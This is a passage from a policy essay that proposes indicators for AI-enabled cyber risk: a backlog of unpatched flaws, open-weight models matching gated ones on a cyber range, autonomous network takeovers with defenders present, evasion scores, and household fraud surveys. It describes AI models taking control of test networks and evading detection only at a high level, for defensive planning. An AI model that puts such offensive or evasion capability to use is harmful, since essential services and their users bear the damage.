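A growing repair backlog is the easiest sign to watch, but the raw total includes false alarms and minor flaws, so governments should count confirmed, serious flaws that have gone unpatched for more than 90 days. If that number keeps rising after the new engineers have started work, open-source repair needs more money, and AI companies may need to send their reports more slowly. If it falls for a year, the surge may have been temporary, and the engineers could move on to helping hospitals install patches. A shorter interval between a flaw's publication and the first attack on it would be a reason to immediately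 spend more on installing patches, regardless of the backlog.

Open-weight models may also catch up with gated ones. In July, Kimi K3 was still clearly behind. If an open-weight model began to solve the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy range as reliably as GPT-6.2 Astra, restricting models of that strength would protect very little. Governments should then move the money for vetting those models' users to the downstream defences that Rescorla favours. Restricting newer, stronger models might still be worthwhile.

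Autonomous attacks on defended networks would be more serious. The published range results come from networks with no security team watching, so the institute could learn a lot by running Zero Energy again with defenders present. If models still took control in most attempts, or if evasion scores started to rise as quickly as exploit-writing scores have, essential services would need more monitoring and better ways to operate by hand.

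Real incidents would be stronger evidence than any test. If a group with few known experts broke into a dozen power companies in the same week and stayed hidden, that would be strong evidence that AI had removed the shortage of experts that Sulmeyer describes. The reserve would be far too small for attacks on that scale, and governments would have reason to take money from almost everything else on the list.

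A yearly survey of a random sample of households would track fraud better than a count of complaints that mention AI, because such complaints will rise as people learn to suspect AI. The survey would also include victims who never report anything, and investigators could examine some of the cases in detail to see what AI contributed. If losses per household rise sharply, governments should spend more on fighting fraud, even if AI contributed little to the rise.
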